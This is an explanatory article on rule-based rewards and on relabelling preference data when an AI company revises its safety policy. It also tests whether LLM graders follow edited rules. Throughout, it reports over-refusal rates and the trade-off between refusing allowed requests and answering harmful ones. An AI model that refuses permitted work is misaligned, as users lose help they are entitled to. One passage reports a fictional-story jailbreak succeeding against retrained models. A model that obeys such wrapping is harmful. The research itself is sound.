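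A person or model must also recognize any new category of prompt. Mu and colleagues assume that the company has a moderation model that finds relevant prompts and labels them. The label determines which rules apply. Human labels matched 85% of their automatic labels for compliance, 90% of those for hard refusal and 96% of those for soft refusal. If a label is wrong, the reward can penalize a good answer even when the grader judges every proposition correctly. If the moderation model cannot detect the new category, Mu and colleagues expect additional work, such as tuning a prompt for another classifier.

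When a company adds a category to its content policy, it must revise the grader prompts that describe the policy and add gold answers on the new topic. It must also decide how many of the new prompts to use. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, soft refusals had poor style when there were only about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as compliance prompts. Raising the number of soft-refusal prompts to roughly match improved the style without harming other results. Changing the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to compliance prompts traded safety against over-refusal. Adding a category can therefore change the model's behavior on old ones, even if their rules stay the same.

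### What the 2024 experiment measured

Mu and colleagues compared three ways of training a model roughly the size of GPT-4. The first, the baseline, used only helpfulness data. The second added human safety data, for which experienced raters obtained four answers to each safety prompt, scored them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. The third instead added the synthetic examples and the rule-based reward to the baseline data.

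Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They labeled 283 of the test requests as deserving an answer and 70 as calling for a hard refusal. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates in the table, so a low value in either pulls it down.

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Allowed requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
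| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with the rule-based reward scored a higher F1 than the one trained on human data because it over-refused far less often, but it was not safer. F1 gives harmful answers and needless refusals equal weight, so a company that considers harmful answers much worse could reasonably prefer the model trained on human data.

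The model trained with the rule-based reward leads the helpfulness baseline by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 respectively, so the two scores are hard to tell apart. But most of the test requests were harmless, which favors a model with no safety training. On 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, the grader flagged disallowed content in 31% of the baseline's answers, 4% of the rule-based model's, and 0.2% of those from the model trained on human safety data.

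The human dataset was also a rather weak baseline. It had needed repairs to stop the model from refusing everything, and a better-balanced dataset might have closed much of the gap. Mu and colleagues have a stronger case on how much human data each method needs. When they cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the size of the gold set, a smaller model scored an F1 of 81.5, compared with 94.1 with the rule-based reward. That comparison relied on the grader, and different people had labelled the two sets.

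In all these tests, Mu and colleagues trained a model to follow one fixed policy. They did not measure how long it takes to update the model after the policy is revised. In the closest experiment, they added the rule-based reward to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which tested a conflict between old and new signals rather than the speed of an edit. They report that, in their experience, correcting a mistake in the rules is "generally a much faster iteration cycle" than collecting human data again, but they give no times. The conference version of their paper omits from its conclusion the remark that the method is easy to update when the desired behavior changes, although its abstract still lists "ease of updating" as an advantage.

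### Where the retraining remains

OpenAI's statement that developers can change rules "without the need for extensive retraining" is accurate for the reward. The grader is a fixed language model, the ordinary reward model can stay as it is, and a laptop can refit the weights.

The main model, however, has to be trained again. In the same announcement, OpenAI describes the reward as a signal for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model's weights. The reward plays no part in users' conversations with the finished model, so they see no difference after an edit until the company releases the retrained model. For Llama 8B, a far smaller model than the ones OpenAI sells, Mu and colleagues put the worst case for the entire training sequence at 80 GPU-days.

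The word "extensive" is ambiguous. OpenAI may have meant that developers can continue training from an existing model, or that the edit can wait for a fine-tuning run they had already planned. Either would save work, but developers would still have to train the model after editing the rule to change its behavior.

OpenAI's move to safe completions is the closest real case to the malware revision, and it took more than editing a list of propositions. Yuan and colleagues describe new example answers, a new reward, and new reinforcement learning. In the example answers, the model chooses between answering directly, giving limited guidance, and refusing with alternatives. The paper doesn't report how long any of this took.

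### Simpler rewards before and since

OpenAI has used some form of rule-based reward since GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early version in which GPT-4 sorted each answer into one of four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, disallowed content, or a safe answer that didn't refuse. In that design, the malware revision would mean rewriting the description of the desired style. There would be no separate propositions to rank, but the grader would have to apply the whole description in one judgment, which Mu and colleagues later tried to avoid.

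In Yuan and colleagues' 2025 method, each safety category has its own written specification, so a company could change the treatment of one topic without touching the others. The reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so it needs no weights fitted to ranked answers. The drawback is that graders must again make broad judgments about safety and helpfulness.

Many newer methods add up points for each criterion that an answer meets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form as a weighted sum of scores, much like the second half of Mu and colleagues' formula. It also reports that technical documents for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe, often only in part, criteria of this kind in training or data preparation, so the approach has spread well beyond OpenAI since 2024.

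Some designs have no fitted weights. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), which concerns training models to forget particular information, uses a fixed table that gives 0 to an answer that leaks the information, 0.4 to one that avoids it but tells the user nothing useful, and 1 to a useful answer on the broader topic. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, includes a comparison method that multiplies simple checks. For example, the agent earns a reward on a sensitive request only if every tool it uses is on a safe list. Removing a tool from that list would take seconds and require no new labels, though the agent would still need training.

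Fixed values make an edit easier to apply, but someone has to choose them well. Mu and colleagues tried hand-set values for their five classes, from 1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed. With these values, 3% of a smaller model's hard refusals had the ideal style, compared with 77% with fitted weights. Multiplying the values by ten raised this to 68%, but the model refused about 12% of allowed requests instead of 6%. Yazdani and colleagues object that fixed points express how much a criterion should count, not how well it separates the answers a model is currently writing. They instead estimate quality from the whole pattern of verdicts and report an average gain of 1.7 points over a standard training method on four sets of tasks.

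Separate criteria for each prompt create a different maintenance problem. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training on 402 prompts about following complex instructions, with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each, or about 3,000 in all. The average score on held-out prompts rose modestly, from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. If a company's policy were spread across a set of criteria that large, revising it would start with finding every criterion that depends on the old text. Mu and colleagues' shared rules avoid this search because one change applies to every prompt of the same response type.

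A company may have to repeat some of the work even when no rule has changed, because a new version of the grader can give different probabilities for the same answers. Under the procedure in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), developers retest the grader on stored examples and on training runs after a version update, but they keep the old decision threshold unless it fails its original test. In one update, one or two examples would have moved the threshold if developers had chosen it again. If they switch to a different grader, they must repeat the full validation. In Mu and colleagues' design, developers would have to check a new grader against the gold set, rescore the synthetic answers and refit the weights.

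## Re-scoring old comparison pairs under the new policy

A company that revises its policy can keep the prompts and answers in its old comparison pairs, discard the labels, and have a grader relabel the pairs under the revised text. The company then doesn't have to pay raters again or give up the pairs. After the malware revision, the grader would check whether refusals in the existing pairs offer a safe alternative, as the revised policy requires.

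Labelling pairs from written principles goes back to Constitutional AI, where Bai and colleagues had a grader choose between newly written answers. Re-scoring uses the same kind of grader on old answers, which saves the work of producing new ones but limits the company to what older models wrote.

### Turning an old label into a new one

The company first selects the pairs that the revision could affect. In the invented set of 1,000 pairs, a classifier that sorts prompts by topic would pick out the 400 pairs whose prompts ask for malware or similar help, and the other 600 would keep their labels. If the new rule covers every hard refusal, the selection should also include requests for hate speech.

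The grader then compares the two answers in each selected pair under the revised text. Language models sometimes favor an answer because of its position, so the grader should judge each pair in both orders. If the result changes with the order, the pair counts as undecided.

Alternatively, the grader can judge each answer separately, as Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Realignment Problem*. They warn against assuming that the old loser must be right whenever the old winner breaks the new policy, a mistake they call the false dichotomy problem. Two separate verdicts produce four possible outcomes:

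| Old winner | Old loser | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Breaks the policy | Keep the label | A full answer on antivirus software beat a refusal |
| Breaks the policy | Complies | Reverse the label | A bare refusal beat a refusal with a safe alternative |
| Breaks the policy | Breaks the policy | Write a new winner or drop the pair | A bare refusal beat working malware |
| Complies | Complies | Compare the two directly | On car thieves' strategies, a refusal beat a broad overview |

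The last row matters most when a revision loosens the policy. In their conference slides, Sen Sharma and colleagues keep these pairs, reasoning that two compliant answers carry no new preference. But the old winner may be a refusal that the new policy merely tolerates, and their method would then keep training the model to prefer it. To avoid this, the company can add a rule that needless refusals are violations, or ask the grader which of two compliant answers is better.

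The grader's biases can also change human labels that the revision shouldn't affect. One safeguard is to grade each pair under both the old and new policies, and change the human label only if the grader's verdict changes. This doubles the grading, but it separates the effect of the edit from ordinary disagreement between the grader and the raters.

Auditors then check a sample by hand. A random 50 of the 1,000 pairs would include only about five of the 100 reversed ones, so auditors should sample the reversed pairs separately from the rest. They can also concentrate on difficult cases. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the answers on which a reward model and the model it trains conflict most, and collecting more human feedback on them.

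Finally, the company trains a new reward model on the corrected pairs and repeats the reinforcement learning. Or it can train the main model on the pairs directly, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is positive if the model has become more likely to give the answer. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, so reversing a label reverses the direction of training on that pair.

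### Better labels under an unchanged standard

Most experiments with machine relabelling concern noisy labels. They test whether a machine can apply the same standard better than the original raters did. The results are evidence about the grading step, but not about whether the method can carry out a change of policy.

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a pool of 100 safety rules to relabel pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. For each pair, a small model selects five rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers are likely to differ most. Llama 3 70B then rates both answers from 0 to 1 on each of the five rules, and the answer with the higher average is labelled as preferred.

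Li and colleagues then trained one reward model on the new labels and another on the original human labels. They tested both on 740 pairs from the safety section of RewardBench, a public test for reward models. The right choice is a refusal in 490 of these pairs and an answer to a harmless question that contains alarming words in the other 250. The table gives the percentage of right choices after training on 5,000 pairs. The row for the 490 pairs is a weighted average of four published scores.

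| Test pairs | Rule-based labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal is right (490) | 95.8 | 89.8 |
| An answer is right (250) | 89.6 | 94.0 |
| All (740) | 93.7 | 91.2 |

Compared with the human labels, the relabelled data made the reward model better at recognizing when to refuse. It also made the model worse at recognizing when to answer, by 4 to 5 points at each of the three dataset sizes tested. The overall score hides some of this loss because nearly two thirds of the test pairs call for a refusal. If both kinds of pair counted equally, the relabelled data's lead would shrink from 2.5 points to 0.8. A company trying to reduce over-refusal might reasonably prefer the human labels.

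This design would also need changes before a company could use it for policy revisions. The small model learned to choose among 100 fixed rules. After an edit, it would still select rules based on the old wording, and it could not select a new rule until someone retrained it. The edited rule also supplies at most a fifth of an answer's score, so four unchanged rules can outweigh it.

A company that distrusts a label can remove the pair or reverse the label. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned set using DPO and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. Five of the methods came in two versions, one that removed suspect pairs and one that reversed their labels. Across the four datasets, removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

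The best method used a committee of six public reward models and flagged a label when most of them disagreed with it. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the trained model scored 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 with the flagged pairs removed, and 3.2 with their labels reversed instead. Yeh and Li explain that reversal helps only if the rater picked the wrong answer. Many flagged pairs had a different fault, such as a vague prompt or two harmful answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between two harmful answers, it agreed with the existing label about half the time, so many of these pairs stayed in the data, which is a good reason to let a grader reject both answers.

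The preference for removing pairs over reversing them doesn't carry over to a policy revision. In noise cleaning, reversing a pair is a guess that the rater made a mistake. After the malware revision, the new text requires the reversal, and removal would throw away the only examples of the refusal the company now wants. The committee of reward models can't help either, because the models don't take policy text as input and score answers by preferences they learned earlier. A language model such as GPT-4o can read a revised policy, but removing the pairs it flagged raised the score on three of Yeh and Li's datasets and lowered it from 6.5 to 5.7 on the fourth.

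Some methods for handling noisy labels would preserve the influence of stale ones. *RE-PO*, a training method presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, estimates the probability that each label is correct and gives doubtful labels less weight. Stale labels were correct when raters gave them, so a method that detects unreliable labels would have no basis for giving them less weight.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger project, used a small amount of human labelling to guide a large amount of machine labelling. It gathered 40 million existing pairs and used 26 million of them to train eight reward models. In the first stage, people labelled a set of pairs under a strict protocol. Whenever the current reward model got one of these wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs, which language models labelled using related human labels as examples.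 Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. One of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters.

This is a promising way to use a limited budget for human labels, but the second stage takes a shortcut that would be risky after a policy change. It keeps the existing labels, without checking them, on pairs where the reward model is already very confident. A reward model trained under the old malware policy would be most confident about the pairs in which a bare refusal won, so those outdated labels would stay in the data. Before using this method, the company would have to relabel its human set under the new policy and train a new reward model on it.

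### Applying a changed policy

Sen Sharma and colleagues did test a change of policy. Their method, TRACE, has a language model sort old pairs by whether each answer complies with the new text. If only the old loser complies, training applies DPO to the reversed pair. If the old winner still complies, training holds the model near its starting behavior on that answer. If neither complies, training makes both answers less likely by minimizing

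$$-\log\sigma\bigl(-r(x,y_w)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(-r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

where $y_w$ is the old winner, $y_l$ is the old loser, $r$ is the DPO score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each term starts at about 0.69 and falls as the model becomes less likely to write that answer.

In one test, GPT-4o wrote two answers to each of 30,000 prompts, one that followed an old policy and one that broke it. The new policy did not change the rules on financial crime and intellectual property. It extended the ban on medical advice to any discussion of alternative medicine, and it replaced a ban on insults with an instruction to be sharply critical when a user asks for criticism. The other test used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and a new policy that ranked 19 kinds of harm by priority, added exceptions for purposes such as education and journalism, and required constructive alternatives on sensitive topics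 where possible. The requirement to offer alternatives resembles the malware revision.

Annotators saw answers from three models without knowing which was which, and chose the one that best followed the new policy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they preferred TRACE to U2A, a method that only suppresses unwanted answers, 81.8% of the time. They preferred a model fully retrained on relabelled pairs to TRACE 68.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The win rate against U2A does not measure how much of the gap between U2A and full retraining TRACE closes, although Sen Sharma and colleagues write on their project page that TRACE closes 81.8% of it.

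Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues treat the fully retrained model as their gold standard. They present the comparison as a test of whether *TRACE*, their name for the 2026 conference version, can approximate a full re-annotation. But no person relabelled the pairs. According to the code repository for that version, GPT-4o produced those labels as well. So the experiment compares two ways of using a grader's verdicts and does not test the quality of new human labels. The 2025 preprint is also inconsistent about the direction of the change. One passage describes restoring a model to the old policy, while the annotators judged answers by the new one.

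The repository also reports how often answers complied with the new policy, again with GPT-4o as the judge. Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.9% after TRACE training on 5,000 pairs and 70.7% on 20,000. Without the sorting step, it reached only 58.1%. Plain DPO on GPT-4o's labels reached 52.2%, but full retraining on such labels reached 73.8% in another test. The repository doesn't explain this difference, so TRACE's advantage over simple relabelling is uncertain.

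Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested how well the method tolerates grading errors by flipping 20% of the sorting labels, and compliance fell from 70.2% to 61.5%. Random flips are a fairly mild test, because a grader that misreads an edited rule will tend to make the same mistake on every pair. The new behavior was also easier to bypass than after full retraining. Wrapping a harmful request in a fictional story worked in 27.3% of attempts on the TRACE models and 11.3% on the fully retrained ones.

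### Answers that no old pair contains

A grader can only choose among the answers it receives. The answers in an old comparison set came from older models, often trained under the old policy, so the behavior the company now wants may be rare or absent in them.

A quarter of the malware pairs in the invented set of 1,000 included a refusal with a safe alternative, but a model trained to give bare refusals would seldom write one. Suppose that all 400 malware pairs contain two refusals and that the old model added a safe alternative to 2% of its refusals. Only about 16 pairs would contain one. A perfect grader would reverse or confirm the labels on those 16 pairs and find no acceptable answer in the other 384.

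Suppressing both answers in those pairs would make a bare refusal less likely without teaching the model what to write instead. Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and offer an optional step in which a person or a language model writes a compliant answer as the new winner. When they evaluated this step, a language model wrote the answers and nobody checked them.

They expect only a small fraction of the data to need such corrections, but their preprint doesn't report how many pairs fell into each group. The fraction could be large. Most of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF failed when Kumar and colleagues checked them against a different policy, and the rejected answers, which raters had considered less safe, probably did no better. Under the new policy in the TRACE experiment, answers should also acknowledge uncertainty and give sources where claims need evidence, which few older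 answers are likely to do.

The shortage affects TRACE even when it is only deciding how much weight to give each pair. To set the weight, TRACE compares the pair's effect on the model with that of a reference batch of supposedly correct pairs. If a prompt has no compliant answer, the algorithm picks one at random from the whole dataset, usually an answer to a different question. A request for malware could then have a helpful reply about tax fraud as its preferred answer.

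Reversing a label can also reward a deliberately bad answer. In the synthetic test, GPT-4o wrote some of the losing answers to violate the ban on insults. The new policy calls for sharp, direct criticism rather than insults, so the grader has to distinguish between them. If it rejects the insult, the pair contains no example of the criticism the company wants.

A company also cannot learn from old answers alone how its retrained model will behave. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) shows that judging a fixed collection of answers generally cannot establish the risk in judging what a model writes by itself. A reward model that ranks every old refusal correctly may still misjudge a new kind of answer.

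Once the company writes new winners for most of the affected pairs, it is doing much the same work as Mu and colleagues, who generated synthetic answers for their rule-based reward. If a current model writes every new winner and a much older one wrote every loser, the reward model may learn to prefer the newer model's style instead of the safe alternative. Having one model write both, as Mu and colleagues did, makes it harder for the reward model to rely on style.

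## Whether graders follow an edited rule

Re-scoring old pairs and computing a rule-based reward both depend on a grader that applies the new text as the company means it. A fair test checks whether the grader changes its verdicts when a rule's meaning changes and keeps them when someone has only reworded the rule.

A grader can easily pass one side of the test while failing the other. If it ignores the policy, its verdict will stay the same however an editor words the policy, but it would also go on rating the bare refusal best after the malware revision. If it reacts to every difference in the text, it will look responsive, but it might start rejecting good refusals because an editor had reordered a sentence.

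### Subtracting the grader's own inconsistency

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the likeliest next word. So if an editor rewords a rule and 8% of verdicts change, some of them might have changed anyway. Weng and colleagues measured this by running each identical prompt three times and counting how often two runs disagreed. They then subtracted that baseline:

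$$\Delta = P_{\text{rewrite}} - P_{\text{rerun}}$$

Here $P_{\text{rewrite}}$ is the share of verdicts that differ between the original policy and the reworded one, and $P_{\text{rerun}}$ is the share of identical reruns that disagree.

Subtracting each grader's random inconsistency can change which one appears more sensitive to wording. In one experiment, rewording the policy changed about 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and about 4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts also changed on 6.8% of identical reruns, compared with 0.7% for Haiku. The difference is 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6 for Haiku, so Haiku is more sensitive to wording. Random inconsistency is still a fault, but a company can reduce it by taking the majority verdict of several runs. Majority voting doesn't correct a grader that reliably misreads one phrasing.

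In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with numerical scales. They kept the criteria but reversed the numbering, so that 1, rather than 5, meant "excellent". A grader that follows the descriptions should pick a different number and give the same rating. On a set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same rating after the reversal 80.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 81.9% of the time. When the prompt was unchanged, Gemma repeated its rating 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 points and GPT-5.4's by about 4.

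The loss exceeded two points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven graders and five test sets. More parameters did not reliably help. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 lost more than the 27-billion version on four of the five sets. These results concern whole-number ratings, such as a seven-point scale for refusals. Kim and colleagues did not test yes-or-no questions, which have no numbering to reverse.

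### Strict, lenient and reworded policies

Weng and colleagues ran the fullest test of both sides. They gave graders records of AI agents at work and a policy with six grounds for calling an agent's behavior unsafe, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorization. Of the 500 records, 300 came from ASSEBench, which experts had labeled by both a strict and a lenient standard, and 200 came from a similar collection called R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and each of the other graders judged between 200 and 300.

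A language model rewrote the policy in three ways to test the effect of wording. For the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization," the first rewrite changes the sentence structure, for example by making private information the subject. The second uses synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third puts the exception first, so the clause begins by allowing authorized sharing and then calls any other sharing a violation.

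Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: how strongly the rule binds, what it covers, its exceptions, who has to justify the action, which verdict applies in case of doubt, and how serious a risk must be. The team certified a rewrite as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged. About 97% passed on the first attempt, and the team kept replacing the rest until all the replacements passed.

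To test whether graders respond to a change in the policy's meaning, the team wrote a strict and a lenient version. The strict version used phrases such as "no exceptions" and included an instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version used phrases such as "clearly and significantly" and included an instruction to lean toward "safe" in borderline cases.

The table gives the results in percent. The rewrite columns show changes in excess of the baseline, and the last column shows all changes.

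| Grader | Disagreement on identical prompts | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exception moved | Three rewrites pooled | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

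The first four graders are models that their developers sell as cheap and fast, and their verdicts clearly depend on the policy. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and 397 of the 398 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should.

The rule's wording also affects the graders' verdicts. The pooled excess of changed verdicts over the baseline was statistically significant for all four graders except GPT-5.4-mini. Moving an exception was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four, and it changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the baseline. The paper's abstract gives that figure as the maximum, but changing the sentence structure changed 10.4% of Gemini's. Gemini also often returned output that a program could not read. If each of those failures counted as a changed verdict, its pooled excess would rise from 7.6% to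 26.6%.

In one record, an agent had found copyrighted public-health material and republished it, which the experts considered safe by both standards. With the original policy, DeepSeek called it safe in all three runs. After the exception was moved, DeepSeek called the same record unsafe and explained that the agent had not verified its authorization to use the material, although the original policy had also required authorization.

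For each of the four graders Weng and colleagues tested, the switch from strict to lenient changed at least three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive rewrite. These results don't support their conclusion that graders respond to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". Some of the certified rewrites may also have changed the meaning a little. In their published example of synonyms, "verified authorization" becomes "confirmed consent", though a court can authorize a disclosure that nobody consented to.

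The switch from strict to lenient is also an easy test, because the two versions specify which verdict to favor when in doubt. Ordinary edits are smaller. When the team softened "must not" to "should avoid", the excess was 6.1% for Gemini and 4.9% for Haiku, but only 1.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and −2.5% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek changed more verdicts when an exception moved than when the rule became weaker, so an editor can't assume that softening a single verb will affect a grader's verdicts.

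The graders' verdicts shifted in the right direction, but they also shifted on many records where the experts' verdicts did not. The test of strict and lenient policies used 200 ASSEBench records. The experts had given different verdicts under their strict and lenient standards on 50 of them and the same verdict on the other 150. Haiku changed its verdict on 34% of the 50 and 31% of the 150, and DeepSeek on 78% and 68%. The experts did not work from the same two texts as the graders, so some of the extra changes may be legitimate. Still, Haiku seems to have become more lenient overall and barely distinguished the 50 borderline records from the rest.

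GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, did better. Equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts slightly less often than identical reruns did, and all 118 of its verdict changes under the lenient policy were toward safe. But Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of the verdict changes caused by rewrites were on clear cases, where the experts had agreed with themselves by both standards and the rewrite had kept the meaning.

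That rating is rather harsh. The 31% is a share of the changed verdicts, not of all verdicts, and it includes random inconsistency. Two thirds of the records in this comparison were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning. If changes had fallen evenly over records and rewrites, about 40% of them would have combined the two. The figure shows that GPT-5.6-sol is sometimes inconsistent on easy cases, but it doesn't show that wording is the cause.

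These scores can't be assumed to hold for another policy. On a second policy about similar topics, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four small graders to the most sensitive, with an excess of 6.1%, while Haiku's fell to 0.5%. Scores can also change over time. When the team later repeated the original test, the effect of sentence structure on Gemini had dropped from 10.4% to 2.1%, perhaps because Google had updated the model. DeepSeek still had trouble with moved exceptions. Both policies were short, and Weng and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions about policies with hundreds of clauses.

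In one of their smaller experiments, they added a version number, a review date and similar notes to the policy text. Of the 43 verdicts that changed across the four small graders, 35 went from safe to unsafe. Some of those changes are noise, but noise alone would not favor one direction so heavily. It is therefore better for a company to keep version numbers in its own records than to include them in the grader's prompt.

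### Reversed criteria on medical conversations

A blunter way to test whether graders respond to a criterion's meaning is to reverse it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that clinicians wrote for each one. They sampled 1,000 conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and LLaMA. They had Mistral-7B rewrite the criteria to reverse their meaning, then checked the results by hand. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged the same answer by the original criterion and by the reversed one.

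A grader that follows the criterion should usually reverse its verdict. Qwen did so for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's.

A grader can be right to give the same verdict after a criterion is reversed. For example, an answer that gives no starting dose for a drug fails both a criterion that asks for the correct dose and one that asks for an incorrect dose. But such cases are unlikely to explain most of the failures, because Qwen also had trouble matching answers to criteria that hadn't been edited. When Mistral wrote one answer designed to meet a criterion and another designed to violate it, Qwen gave the expected pair of verdicts in 37.7% of 493 cases, little better than when the criterion changed and the answer stayed the same.

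Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the grader's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the answer. The classifiers did better than chance. The grader may have learned to associate certain phrasings with a pass or a fail, but some criteria are also easier to meet than others, which could explain the result.

The paper states that its findings do not reflect a limit of model capacity, but the only grader tested was a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024. Although the result is a good reason not to use a grader that small, it provides little evidence about the best graders of 2026.

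Newer graders can follow a change of content closely, even when the new content is a mistake. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models graded reports on the security of invented cloud systems using a list of yes-or-no checks, all of which a report had to meet. The graders passed between 96% and 100% of the correct reports when a person had written the checks, but between 0% and 4% when they used 12 checks written by a model. The model-written checks required things the task did not, such as advice on fixing each problem, and all three graders enforced those requirements. This suggests that a strong grader will apply an editor's mistakes as faithfully as the changes the editor intended, though the study did not test reversed rules and every grader came from one company.

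How much a reversal matters also depends on the design. In the rule-based reward that Mu and colleagues built, reversing the requirement on "Additional Content" does not change the question the grader answers, so that edit cannot cause the failure seen on HealthBench. That failure becomes a risk when the grader reads the requirement itself, such as when it re-scores old pairs under a whole policy or applies a reworded proposition.

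### Grader size and accuracy

A grader may answer a question incorrectly even if the question stays the same. Mu and colleagues compared graders of four sizes, the largest about the size of GPT-4, on their gold set of 518 answers.

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy, all propositions | Accuracy on "Additional Content" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 91.7% |
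| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 8.2% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 10.1% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

Mean accuracy rises steadily with grader size, but accuracy on "Additional Content" does not. The extra small grader scored 92% on this proposition and the small grader scored 8%, far below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. The two scores add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if one grader nearly always answered yes, the other nearly always answered no, and about 92% of the correct labels were the same. "Inability to Comply" shows the same pattern, with 5.6% for the extra small grader and 94.4% for the small one.

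If this explanation is right, the extra small grader scored 92% without understanding the answers. A grader that always gave the same reply would also beat the largest grader's 88.8%. The largest grader may still be far more useful, since it may recognize the rarer label, but we can't tell from the published accuracy whether it does.

This proposition matters most for the malware revision. Even the largest grader got about one answer in nine wrong, and a company that used it would put those errors into the reward. The team had also tuned its prompts on this gold set, so accuracy on new answers could be lower.

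Graders have improved since 2024. When Asgari and colleagues had two other Claude 5.5 models repeat the work of their usual grader, the answers matched on 97% to 98% of 4,806 narrow yes-or-no decisions. Related models can share mistakes, so this agreement doesn't establish that the answers were accurate. Putting the same check into a longer or shorter list changed 2.1% to 3.5% of answers, only slightly more than the 0% to 3.2% that changed on a rerun with no changes. Adding a check to such a list therefore probably won't change the answers to the other checks much.

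Better training may help smaller graders. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to judge by whatever criteria it receives and to ignore cues such as length and answer order. Its agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. They did not test what happens when someone edits a criterion.

A company could also convert the criteria into a fixed scoring specification before grading starts. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that, in tests with GPT-4o-mini, this kept scores relatively stable when the criteria were reordered or paraphrased, while scores from methods that relied on the raw text shifted more. If the meaning of a rule changed, the company would have to rebuild the specification and check that it captured the change.

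### Checks to run before training

An editor can test the grader on stored answers before anyone trains a model on its verdicts. The editor can reverse the rule to see whether the verdicts change, reword it without changing its meaning to see whether they stay the same, and compare the verdicts with a new gold set of correctly labeled answers.

To test whether a grader follows a rule's wording, the editor can reverse a single proposition, such as by replacing "offers a safe alternative" with "offers no safe alternative", and have the grader judge the same answers again. For each answer, the two probabilities of "yes" should add up to about one. If the grader gives 0.9 to both, it is not following the wording. The reversed proposition has to be the exact opposite of the original, so that every answer meets one version and fails the other.

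If the grader reads a whole policy, the editor can compare the grader's verdicts under the old and new texts. After the malware revision, the grader should prefer a refusal with a safe alternative to a bare refusal. It should still prefer a full answer about antivirus software to a refusal. The sample needs both cases where the verdict should change and cases where it should stay the same, because a grader that has become more lenient about everything would pass a test with only the first kind.

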